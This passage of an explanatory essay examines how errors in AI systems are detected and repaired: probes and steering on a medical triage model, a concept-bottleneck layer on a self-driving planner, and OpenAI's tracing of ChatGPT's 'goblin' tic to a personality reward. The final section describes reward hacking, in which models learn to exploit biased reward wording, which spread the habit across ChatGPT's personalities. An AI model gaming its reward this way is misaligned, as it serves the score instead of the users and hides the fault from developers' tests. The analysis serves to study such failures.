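One of the two models, Steerling-8B, has a concept bottleneck. This layer represents the input as 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can overwrite. Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards (35%). The other model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, is a general-purpose model from Alibaba. It caught 65 hazards (45%) and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases.

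### A gap of 53 points

Basu and colleagues trained a probe on each of Qwen's 28 layers, using activations averaged over the whole input, and tested each probe on cases left out of its training. The best probe had an AUROC (the same measure as the AUC in the X-ray study) of 0.982, meaning it scored a random hazard higher than a random harmless case 98.2% of the time. The researchers subtract Qwen's 45% sensitivity from this figure and describe the difference, 53 percentage points, as a gap between what the model knows and what it does.

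AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while sensitivity also depends on the cut-off for raising an alarm. If two hazards score 0.4 and 0.3 and two harmless cases score 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the sensitivity is zero.

Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly, while Qwen answered 281 of 400 (70%) correctly, a gap of 26 points. Qwen's yes-or-no answers can also be converted to an AUROC by averaging the share of hazards it caught and the share of harmless cases it did not flag. The result is 0.65, which is 33 points below the probe's AUROC.

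The list of phrases makes the gap look larger too. The prompt addressed a care coordinator, so Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which isn't on the list. With a refined list, Qwen caught 105 of the 144 hazards (73%). If the refined list added no false alarms, Qwen's accuracy was 80% and the gap in accuracy was 16 points. Some of the remaining misses may be scoring errors, because Qwen could correctly point out a privacy problem without sending anyone to a doctor.

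A model can also miss hazards because its cut-off for referring patients is too high. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) treats a triage decision as combining the probability of an emergency with a judgement of how much worse it is to miss one than to refer a patient needlessly. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a needless referral, referring the patient is worthwhile when the probability is above 1/(1 + *r*). This cut-off is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. Developers could lower the model's cut-off by changing the instructions, or they could ask the model for a probability and apply their own cut-off. Basu and colleagues didn't test whether either change would have caught the hazards Qwen missed.

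### Four attempts to change the answers

In Steerling, the researchers set the 20 concepts most closely associated with each case's type of hazard to fixed values. In Qwen, they used a sparse autoencoder to find hazard features and raised 20 of them to their average level in the hazards Qwen had caught, or to double that level. The other two methods, activation patching and what the researchers call a truthfulness separator vector, both subtract the average activations for missed hazards from those for caught hazards and add the resulting direction while the model runs, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. Because these two are so similar, the study is closer to a comparison of three methods than of four.

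The table shows how many misses each method corrected and how many correct detections it broke. The Steerling figures cover only the physician-written hazards.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: autoencoder features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
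| Qwen: activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Editing Steerling's hazard concepts did no better than editing random ones. Oddly, the best setting turned the hazard concepts off. After the researchers turned off random concepts, the model caught 31% of the hazards it had missed before and 38% of those it had caught before, so its new answers had little relation to its old ones. The original answers involved random sampling, so a second run of the unedited model might also have changed many of them. Without that run, the comparison can't separate the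 effect of the edit from chance. The chosen concepts were also poor targets for editing, since their average value was nearly the same for caught hazards (0.053) as for missed ones (0.051).

The autoencoder's result is hard to interpret for a different reason. Basu and colleagues trained it on 62,662 token activations, fewer than four for each of its 16,384 features and a tiny fraction of what OpenAI used for GPT-4o. About 1,455 features were active on each token, so it was hardly sparse. They think later layers compensated for the edit. An edit that never reached the output would also have produced zero changes, and they don't describe a check for this. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a check: a push of zero strength left the text unchanged, and stronger pushes had larger effects. Pushes along directions chosen in seven different ways then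 changed the outputs, but not as intended.

A similar failure in another study makes the result more believable. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) took an autoencoder feature that responded to invented names in a small model and amplified it by up to 50 times. The model still didn't refuse more questions about things that don't exist, and it answered two fewer questions about real things correctly.

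The separator vector did best, raising the number of hazards Qwen caught from 65 to 80. The effect is probably real, because at strength 5 the vector had a net gain of 10 while a random direction had a net loss of 6. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10. They also computed the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it might do worse on new cases.

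The paper does not report how many false alarms occurred under steering, and that number could reverse the result. A vector could correct misses just by making Qwen recommend a doctor more often to everyone. If it turned 7% of the 216 harmless cases that Qwen had judged correctly into false alarms, the 15 new errors would cancel the whole gain.

Keyword scoring may bias these results. Basu and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because it affects steered and unsteered answers alike, but their argument isn't convincing. If the refined list kept all the original detections, about 40 of the 79 misses were not misses. The vector would then partly represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the corrections might only be changes of wording.

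### Information that the answer may not use

The triage probe, like the grass probe in the cow example, may detect information that the model doesn't use. The probe on the first layer, where Qwen has barely begun to process the text, had an AUROC of 0.964, less than two points below the best probe. Much of the signal probably comes directly from the words, since a message that mentions a swollen throat is likely to describe a hazard however the model processes it. A classifier trained on the words alone would show how much the model adds, but the study didn't include one.

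The probe may also have learned where a case came from. The physician wrote 92% of the hazards, while 73% of the harmless cases were real messages. Ranking every physician-written case above every real message would give an AUROC of about 0.83. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes this problem in a study of when a language model should speak up in a conversation. When its researchers trained and tested probes within a single type of conversation, the probes' ability to predict the decision before the model had reasoned fell close to that of a text-only baseline.

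The source of the cases can't explain all of the probe's success, though. There are 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a harmless case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranked about 660 of these pairs wrongly. The physician wrote both cases in 8,976 of the pairs. Even if all the errors were in that group, the probe ranked about 92% of the group correctly. It must have picked up differences between the physician's hazard and harmless cases, in medical content, style or both.

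The probe also used activations averaged over the whole input, so it can't show whether the information reaches the point where the model begins its answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked at that point in three models, using 60 triage cases. In Qwen3-8B, a newer relative of the model in the first study, a probe applied to the patient description recognized emergencies with an AUROC of almost 1. At the last token before the answer, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. In two Gemma models from Google, it fell only to between 0.80 and 0.88.

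If this happens in Qwen 2.5 too, the model may process the description well and then fail to carry its urgency forward to the answer. But the evidence comes from only one layer per model. The probes also used autoencoder features that rebuilt Qwen's activations with an error of about 34%, so they may have missed a signal.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that error rates depend on how the model has to answer. The smaller Gemma model was right on 55% of the cases when it had to choose a letter and 72% when it answered freely, while the larger one did better with letters (82% against 72%). They tried two edits to change the effect of the answer format on the smaller model, but these altered at most 2 of its 60 answers. That agrees with the poor results of Basu and colleagues, although the edits didn't target urgency. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the comparison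 of all four methods.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

Even when a model does use the information, the best direction for detecting it can be a poor one for steering. Suppose the first of an activation's two numbers is the case's urgency plus the length of the message, and the second is the length alone. Subtracting the second from the first gives the urgency exactly, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But if hazards and harmless cases are equally long on average, the group averages differ only in the first number, along the direction (1, 0). Pushing the activation along the probe's direction wrongly lowers the second number, and it raises the first only 71% as much as a push of the same size along (1, 0).

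Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in three language models, comparing directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the two group averages did. For positive and negative sentiment, the two directions steered about equally well. The probe's weaker steering can't account for the weak results on Qwen, because the separator vector there was already a difference between averages.

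Whether a direction that detects an error can also correct it depends partly on the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues found a single direction that both detected and removed unwanted formatting marks in every test. For questions about invented places and people, detection was perfect, but the direction that best separated them from real questions made the model refuse less often. They partly solved this by rotating another detection direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusals. The model then refused 73% of the questions with obviously invented names, 60% of those with plausible invented names, and 1.8% of the real questions. The test included only 30 invented questions of each kind.

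Changing a single direction is sometimes not enough. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), steering towards a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random push. Replacing all the activations over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another case produced the intended action 20.8% of the time. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) had some success with steering alone on 80 questions about supplied documents, where the model was supposed to refuse or point out that the documents conflicted. So steering doesn't always fail as it did in triage, which the toxic persona feature had already shown.

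### Asking the model to try again

A developer can also use a probe to decide when to ask the model for another answer, without changing its activations. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried this with Gemma 2 2B, a small model that often gets three-digit additions wrong. They read its activations at the equals sign, just before it gives the sum. One set of probes predicted the first digit of the model's answer and another predicted the first digit of the correct answer, both with more than 90% accuracy in the last layers. Probes that predicted whether the model was about to make a mistake were about as accurate.

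They also checked whether the probes were doing the sums themselves. At layer 5, a probe could read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could predict the correct sum well until much later in the model. A probe that could add should have succeeded at layer 5, which suggests that the later layers contain at least a partial result of the model's own calculation. The triage probe, by contrast, worked almost as well on the first layer as on any other.

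Sun and colleagues then used the probes on 685 steps from word problems. The detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. They had the model redo each flagged step after adding a remark that it looked suspicious. This corrected 21 of the 178 errors (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged. A more forceful remark corrected fewer errors and made one of the correct steps wrong.

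This is a safer repair than any in the triage study, but it corrects a smaller share of the errors than the separator vector did. The remark indicates that something is wrong without supplying the correct sum. The study also did not compare this repair with asking the model to repeat every step. The model almost never changed a correct step when asked again, so repeating every step might have corrected at least as many errors, though it would have taken more computation. For addition, a developer could send the flagged steps to a calculator, which would correct all 178.

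Getting a model to withhold a wrong answer can also be easier than getting it to give the right one. Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "I don't know" on trivia questions. The share of questions a model declined rose by 18 to 44 percentage points when its wrong answers varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points when it kept repeating the same wrong answer. On questions the model had answered correctly in at least one other attempt, steering led it to the right answer about as rarely as a random push did.

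### Detection, explanation and correction

The triage study's method detects errors well. A developer could flag a case whenever the probe indicates a hazard and Qwen's answer doesn't, without knowing why the two disagree. To explain the error, the developer would have to identify what made Qwen miss the hazard, such as a high cut-off or a signal that fades before the answer, and predict what would happen if that cause changed. Basu and colleagues offer explanations for why their edits failed, but they didn't establish why Qwen made the errors. Their results therefore show that detecting an error isn't enough to correct it, but provide much less evidence about whether a developer who understood the error could correct it.

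They also tested only edits made while the model runs and left retraining to future work. Retraining could still succeed, as it largely did when Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4o on a few good examples. For triage, a developer could fine-tune Qwen on cases like the ones it missed, then test it on new ones, counting false alarms as well as misses. The probe might help choose the training cases, but the physicians' labels would be enough to find them.

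Basu and colleagues also suggest using the probe as a monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the monitor caught 95% of hazards and raised false alarms on 5% of harmless messages. If 60 of 1,000 messages were hazards, the same 6% share as in the real messages, it would flag 57 hazards and 47 harmless messages. Staff would review 104 messages, and the monitor would miss 3 hazards. Under the original keyword scoring, Qwen caught only 3 of the 12 hazards among the real messages. Twelve real hazards are too few to establish whether the probe would reach 95%, so a clinic would need to test it on many more before relying on it.

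## A self-driving car that shows the concepts behind its decisions

The triage probe could read urgency from Qwen's activations, but Qwen may not have used that information in its answers. Developers can avoid this uncertainty with a concept bottleneck model, which first calculates a value for each concept on a fixed list, then works out its answer from those values alone. For example, a cow classifier might score a picture for hooves, horns and grass. If its last step gave grass a large weight, developers could read that weight directly.

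In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues describe the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which adds such a layer to a finished neural network. The researchers, from MIT and the self-driving company Motional, tested it on a real car. They released a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the final version on 2 September 2026. In three tests, the concepts shown on the dashboard contradicted what the person behind the wheel believed about the car. In one, the car was stopping safely every time, and the concepts gave the first sign that its planning software would have hit a cyclist.

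### How the car chooses a path

A self-driving car's software works in stages. The perception stage turns sensor readings into a description of the scene, with the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then picks a trajectory, the path the car should take next, and a controller carries it out. Motional's planner works in four steps:

1. One network summarizes the scene as a list of numbers.
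2. Another network proposes several candidate trajectories.
3. A third combines the scene summary with each candidate *i* to produce a new list, *zᵢ*.
4. A reward layer *R* turns each *zᵢ* into a single number, *rᵢ*, which is higher the more the candidate resembles what a human driver would do.

The car follows the candidate with the highest reward. The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour instead of having developers specify one.

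The numbers in *zᵢ* mean nothing to a person. Kenny and colleagues therefore replaced the reward layer with a concept classifier *C*, followed by a new reward layer *R′*:

*cᵢ* = *C*(*zᵢ*), then *r′ᵢ* = *R′*(*cᵢ*).

Each entry in *cᵢ* stands for a type of driving situation, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new reward layer receives only these entries, so the choice of trajectory must be based on these concepts. The dashboard shows the values for the chosen trajectory as percentages.

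The researchers left the first three steps of the planner unchanged and trained only the two new layers. The classifier learned to match labels that describe each scene, and the reward layer learned to pick the same trajectories as the original planner. Concept bottleneck models usually need a lot of labelled data, which Towards Data Science's *Now You See Me (CME)* describes as their main drawback. CW-Net also needed a lot, with a training set of 130 million scenes, each with several labelled concepts, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. But CW-Net lets developers keep a planner they have already trained.

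Suppose the car has two candidates, "carry on" and "stop", and the reward for each is twice its value for "approaching stopped vehicle" minus its value for "close to another vehicle". If carrying on has values of 0.2 and 0.6, its reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If stopping has values of 0.7 and 0.5, its reward is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. The car stops because stopping has the higher reward, and the dashboard shows 70% for "approaching stopped vehicle".

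Suppose the stopped-vehicle concept had instead been 0.7 for both candidates. Carrying on would score 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, and stopping would still score higher, at 0.9. The dashboard would show the same percentages, but the concept would have made no difference to the choice. A concept can therefore have a high percentage for the chosen trajectory without having affected the decision. To find out which concepts did affect it, a developer would have to compare the concepts across all the candidates, or change one value and recalculate the rewards. CW-Net makes both easy, because only one layer lies between the concepts and the rewards.

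### Driving performance and concept accuracy

The researchers first tested the planner in simulation on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the best entries in the nuPlan competition, although it was slightly weak at starting from a stop. The researchers report that adding CW-Net changed its scores by less than 1% on every measure, but two error measures in their table improved by slightly more than that.

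So the concept layer barely reduced driving performance. But these are overall scores, and two planners could each fail in 10 scenes out of 1,000 with no failures in common. CW-Net's concepts help determine CW-Net's decisions, so they explain the original planner only where the two make the same choice for the same reason.

The classifier was much less impressive at recognizing the concepts. On scenes it hadn't trained on, its mean accuracy was 54%, with a recall of 77% (the share of real cases it found), a precision of 23% (the share of its detections that were right) and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.31. For a concept with exactly these rates, if 100 scenes contained a stopped vehicle, the classifier would find 77 of them and raise about 258 false alarms. These rates are averages, and the classifier may recognize some concepts far better than others. MIT News credits the large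 dataset with making concept recognition accurate in a wide range of settings, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint's figures. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the supplementary results also show classification errors.

It is odd that the car drives as well as before if the concepts are so often wrong. Many false alarms may be harmless, because a slow vehicle and a stopped one call for much the same response. Or the values may contain information that their names don't describe. The reward layer receives an exact number for each concept rather than a yes or no, so a small difference in "close to cyclist" could help it tell a gentle bend from a sharp one. The decision would still pass through the concepts, as the researchers say, but the names would be a poor guide to it. Someone could test this by rounding every value to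 yes or no before it reaches the reward layer. If the car then drove much worse, the names would be leaving out a lot of the information the planner uses.

### Parked vehicles and a traffic cone

The road tests took place on a closed course or a private lot. An experienced safety driver switched on self-driving at the start of each test and took over if the car drove unsafely. An engineer and a researcher also rode in the car.

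In the first of the three events, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed that the concept "close to another vehicle" was active, and vehicles were parked nearby. When the driver manually moved the car farther from them, the concept's value fell and the car started moving again. The researchers also fitted a line relating this value to the car's speed across their tests. The value at which the line reached zero speed accurately predicted when the car would stop and start in this event.

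This is an example of a counterfactual test, which changes the supposed cause of a decision and checks whether the decision changes too. The test was necessary because, during this event, the car was running a variant of CW-Net that calculates the concepts alongside the decision without feeding them into it. In this variant, the concepts have the same weakness as the triage probe. The driver's test supports the parked-vehicle explanation, but moving the car also changed its view of everything else. Moving the parked vehicles instead of the car would have been a cleaner test. The planner's general weakness at starting from a stop may also have helped keep the car stuck.

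In the second event, the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. They stretched the recordings of the two runs in time to align them and measured the distance between them. The distance was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for the speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. In the other tests too, the car tended to slow down when this concept rose above 0.5.

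Removing the cone showed clearly that the car would stop even without it, but this is weaker evidence that a falsely detected vehicle caused the stop. The concepts did feed into the decision, but as the example with two candidates shows, a high value isn't always the one that matters. The researchers could settle this by replaying the recording with "approaching stopped vehicle" set to a low value for every candidate and checking whether the planner still chose to stop. The preprint reports no such test.

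Even if the concept did cause the stop, the planner may not have represented a vehicle on the road. The classifier receives the candidate trajectory together with the scene, so a plan to brake to a halt may be enough to resemble "approaching stopped vehicle". The concept list is also fixed, so if something else about that spot favored stopping, CW-Net could express it only through the concepts it had. For example, a list without a concept for water could describe a flooded road only by other things it resembled. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can link a stop to this type of scene but can't explain why the scene seems to be of that type.

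### The cyclist

In the third event, the driver approached a cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. That speed determined how fast the car went afterwards. In the first round of tests, the car stopped for the cyclist every time, but the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1% throughout. The driver gradually noticed the low reading and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds.

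The researchers later found that the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner hadn't accounted for them and had chosen trajectories that would have led to a collision. The car's built-in safety rules had overruled the planner and stopped the car. The driver was therefore right to be extra cautious.

This is the most valuable of the three events because watching the car would never have revealed the fault. The backup system hid it, so an engineer who counted collisions would have given the planner a perfect score. The game-playing agent that ran past the coin, by contrast, failed visibly once somebody had moved the coin. The planner would have been dangerous in any situation that the backup rules didn't cover.

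However, developers could have found this problem without CW-Net or labelled scenes by logging each time the safety rules overruled the planner. CW-Net's advantages were that it gave a warning while the car was moving and didn't require anyone to suspect a conflict between the two systems beforehand. It may also work in cases that a log would miss, such as when the planner stops for a cyclist only because a van is parked behind the bicycle.

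### Missing inputs or missing examples

The low reading showed that the planner handled cyclists badly, but not why. The preprint's description of the test attributes the problem to a lack of suitable input features for cyclists. Its conclusion suggests that the training data may have had too few scenes with cyclists, or that the focal loss was ineffective. Focal loss is a training rule that gives more weight to examples that are hard to classify, and developers often use it for rare categories. The later accounts favour the first explanation. MIT News reports that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, and The Rundown reports that the planner wasn't set up to take in cyclists at all.

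These explanations call for different repairs. If the description that reaches the planner leaves out cyclists, the planner receives the same input for a road with a cyclist as for an empty one, so it has to respond the same way to both, however many hours of driving with cyclists it trains on. More data might even do harm. Because human drivers slow down for cyclists missing from the planner's input, training could lead the planner to slow down wherever there is a bicycle lane, and it would then fail to slow down for cyclists on roads without one. If the description does include cyclists but the training data contain few of them, the obvious remedy is to add more scenes with cyclists.

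Broad training data can therefore help only with differences that reach the model. The earlier cases met this condition, since a picture of a cow on sand always shows the sand. But in a system built in stages, one stage can discard information before the next can learn from it. Developers can check for this without retraining by deleting the cyclist from a recorded scene and comparing what the planner receives in the two versions. If the planner's input doesn't change, the fault lies in the input. If the input changes but the planner's output doesn't, the training data or the training method is a more likely cause.

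They could also have found the gap before the car drove anywhere by checking the classifier's recall for each concept separately. An average recall of 77% over all the concepts can hide one that the classifier almost never finds. CW-Net keeps the planner's earlier steps frozen, so its classifier can recognize only what those steps still represent. Low recall for "close to cyclist", despite plenty of labelled examples, would have suggested that those steps had lost the information.

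Kenny and colleagues slightly overstate what the concepts show when they claim that they highlight which parts of the training distribution influence the car's behaviour. A high value for "approaching stopped vehicle" means that a scene resembles the training scenes with that label. It doesn't show that those scenes taught the planner to stop, because the original planner learned to drive by imitating people, and the researchers introduced the labels only when they trained CW-Net. Their earlier method, which compared a situation with specific example scenes, at least gave engineers particular recordings to look at. The researchers suggest combining the two methods.

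### Whether the explanations help people

The safety driver in the three events saw the display in repeated tests, so he or she might have become more careful around the cyclist anyway. To get better evidence, the researchers recreated the events in an online study with 120 people. Control participants got a generic explanation, while the others got CW-Net's. All participants rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 without it. The difference is about 1.6 times the typical spread of ratings within a group, which is very large for a study of this kind.

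The study mainly shows that people give up a wrong explanation when they see a better one. It doesn't measure whether they can predict what the car will do next. It also used only events in which the researchers believed the concepts pointed to the right answer. Because the concepts had an average precision of 23%, a driver would often see one that didn't match the road. A fair test would include those moments, when some people might abandon a correct belief because the dashboard contradicted it.

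The published version addresses the first of these problems. The Rundown describes one online study with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people that compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. Speed and steering help people predict what a car will do, so this is a harder test than comparing the concepts with a generic explanation. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report, adds that the benefit was greatest where the car's behaviour went against people's first intuition. However, a person was driving the car when the researchers recorded the public-road scenes for the 99-person study, and nobody has shown that the explanations reduce crashes.

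Drivers also have less time than people watching recordings at home. According to The Rundown, the project's web page says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages and that a production display must not distract them. The safety driver took several runs to notice that the cyclist reading was low. A display that warned drivers only when perception had detected a cyclist but the cyclist reading stayed near zero would demand much less attention, and the car already calculates both the detection and the reading.

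### From explanation to repair

There is little evidence that CW-Net led to a better planner. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, written for Motional, Tomov (2026) says the explanation helped the researchers "ultimately resolve" the stops near the cone, but he doesn't describe what they changed or how the car behaved afterwards. MIT News says only that the information about the cyclist could help engineers fix the model. Without a test of the planner before and after a repair, the case is much stronger evidence that CW-Net helps engineers find the cause of an error than that it helps them correct one.

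Setting "close to cyclist" to 100% whenever perception detects a cyclist would probably leave the planned trajectory unchanged or change it in some unhelpful way. Editing concepts in the triage model Steerling did no better than editing random ones, and a similar result seems likely here because the new reward layer learned to copy a planner that ignored cyclists, so nothing in its training linked this concept to stopping. To fix the problem, engineers would have to add cyclists to the planner's inputs, retrain it on drives that include them, and repeat the tests in simulation with the backup rules switched off, so that a safe stop could come only from the planner.

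The planner Motional used was also an easy test case. Tomov describes it as an earlier, experimental version with "notable gaps", and according to The Rundown, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. A planner with obvious faults has many failures for an explanation method to reveal. In a mature planner, the remaining failures would be rarer and more likely to involve situations that nobody had thought to include in the list of concepts.

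## How OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to a training reward

OpenAI has given a fuller account of repairing a fault than Motional has. From late 2025, ChatGPT mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in its metaphors. It called ovens "filthy little goblins" in an answer to one user, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, traces the habit to a training reward for one optional personality and describes what the company changed.

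### From complaints to one personality

OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include both words in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming at the time, and its account doesn't give either word's original frequency.

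A few months later, the creatures appeared even more often in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality, a setting that changes ChatGPT's style. Each personality works by placing a standing instruction, called a system prompt, before the conversation. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality describes an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and asks for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other personalities had (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

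OpenAI argues that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the concentration under Nerdy could still have come from something other than training, such as the prompt, which encourages whimsy, or the users, who may ask about fantasy games more often than other people do. A comparison between models makes these two explanations less likely. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports from OpenAI's chart that mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to about 40 times the earlier level. The prompt or its users could explain such a rise only if they had changed a great deal between the two models.

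### Comparing rewards on the same task

OpenAI suspected that the goblins came from the reinforcement learning that teaches its models to follow personality instructions. In this training, reward signals score the model's answers. The researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

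Comparing answers to the same task matters because the word "goblin" is more likely to come up in some tasks than in others. If the researchers had pooled all the answers, a reward that gave fantasy stories high scores would have seemed to favour the word itself.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked or how much higher the scores were. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with higher scores in 16 of them. A fair coin flipped 21 times would come up heads 16 or more times in about 1.3% of attempts, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few datasets. Chance becomes a little more likely if the researchers looked at dozens of rewards and picked the most suspicious one.

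The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word "goblin" from the effect of the style around it. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. OpenAI could have tested the word alone by changing "sensible little goblin" to "sensible little thing" and scoring the answer again, but its account describes no such test. The distinction matters more for fixing the habit than for explaining it, because if the reward favoured goblins only as a sign of playfulness, a replacement that also rewards playfulness could produce some other tic.

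A slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. Suppose 1% of playful answers mention a goblin, and each round of training raises the odds of a mention by 10%. After 50 rounds, the odds are about 117 times as high, and 54% of playful answers mention a goblin.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports this part of the explanation. It describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with rewards that were each deliberately given one known bias. When the bias favoured certain wording, the model learned to exploit it on both datasets. From some point in training, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score stalled or fell. Some affected models lost little on general tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem. The goblins didn't show up as a sudden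 drop in any of OpenAI's test scores either.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written with the Nerdy prompt, so it doesn't directly explain goblins in other conversations. To check whether the habit was spreading, OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

The same proportional increase can add very different numbers of goblin mentions. If 78 in every 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 in every 10,000 other answers mention a goblin, doubling both rates adds 78 mentions per 10,000 answers in the first group and only 1 in the second. But the second group is much larger, and its users had not asked for a nerdy mentor.

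The agent that ran past the coin suggests why a reward in one condition can affect behaviour in others. On Nerdy tasks, a model that mentions goblins only when the prompt is nerdy earns the same reward as one that mentions them everywhere. Training can favour the narrower rule only if it includes other tasks and discourages goblins on them. Because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, an adjustment that makes the word more likely in one setting can easily make it more likely in the rest.

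In the released models, the habit clearly reached other personalities, but apparently much less strongly and less evenly than OpenAI's training comparison alone would suggest. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 737% under the "Quirky" personality, 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default one, and fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". If the habit had spread in full proportion, mentions under the default personality would have risen fortyfold too. Other stages of training may have reduced them again outside the Nerdy condition, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

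OpenAI also describes a second route, through the data for later training:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers put some of those answers into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The fine-tuned model uses the word even more readily.

At the fourth step, a model that trains on these examples can learn the word from them even if no reward favours it. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, the next model, and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Searching for words is much simpler than calculating influence functions.

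GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the second route well, but it doesn't show how much each route contributed, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining GPT-5.5 without the suspect examples.

### An independent test with goblins

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit learned with one prompt spreads to others. They had a model write answers that always mentioned a goblin, then fine-tuned small open models on those answers with various system prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit hardly spread. Goblins appeared 61.9 percentage points more often with that prompt than with other prompts on average.

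The result changed when the model had already learned to mention goblins in ordinary conversations with no system prompt. The table shows the share of answers that mention a goblin, and the figures for specific prompts are averages over three such prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | With the specific prompt | With other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With a specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
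| First without a system prompt, then with a specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The second round of training raised the rate with other prompts by about 22 points in a model that already had the habit, but the same training alone left that rate near zero. If large models behave similarly, a few goblins in general fine-tuning data could cause later training on one personality to spread the habit much further. Reusing model outputs would then matter more than OpenAI's account of direct transfer implies.

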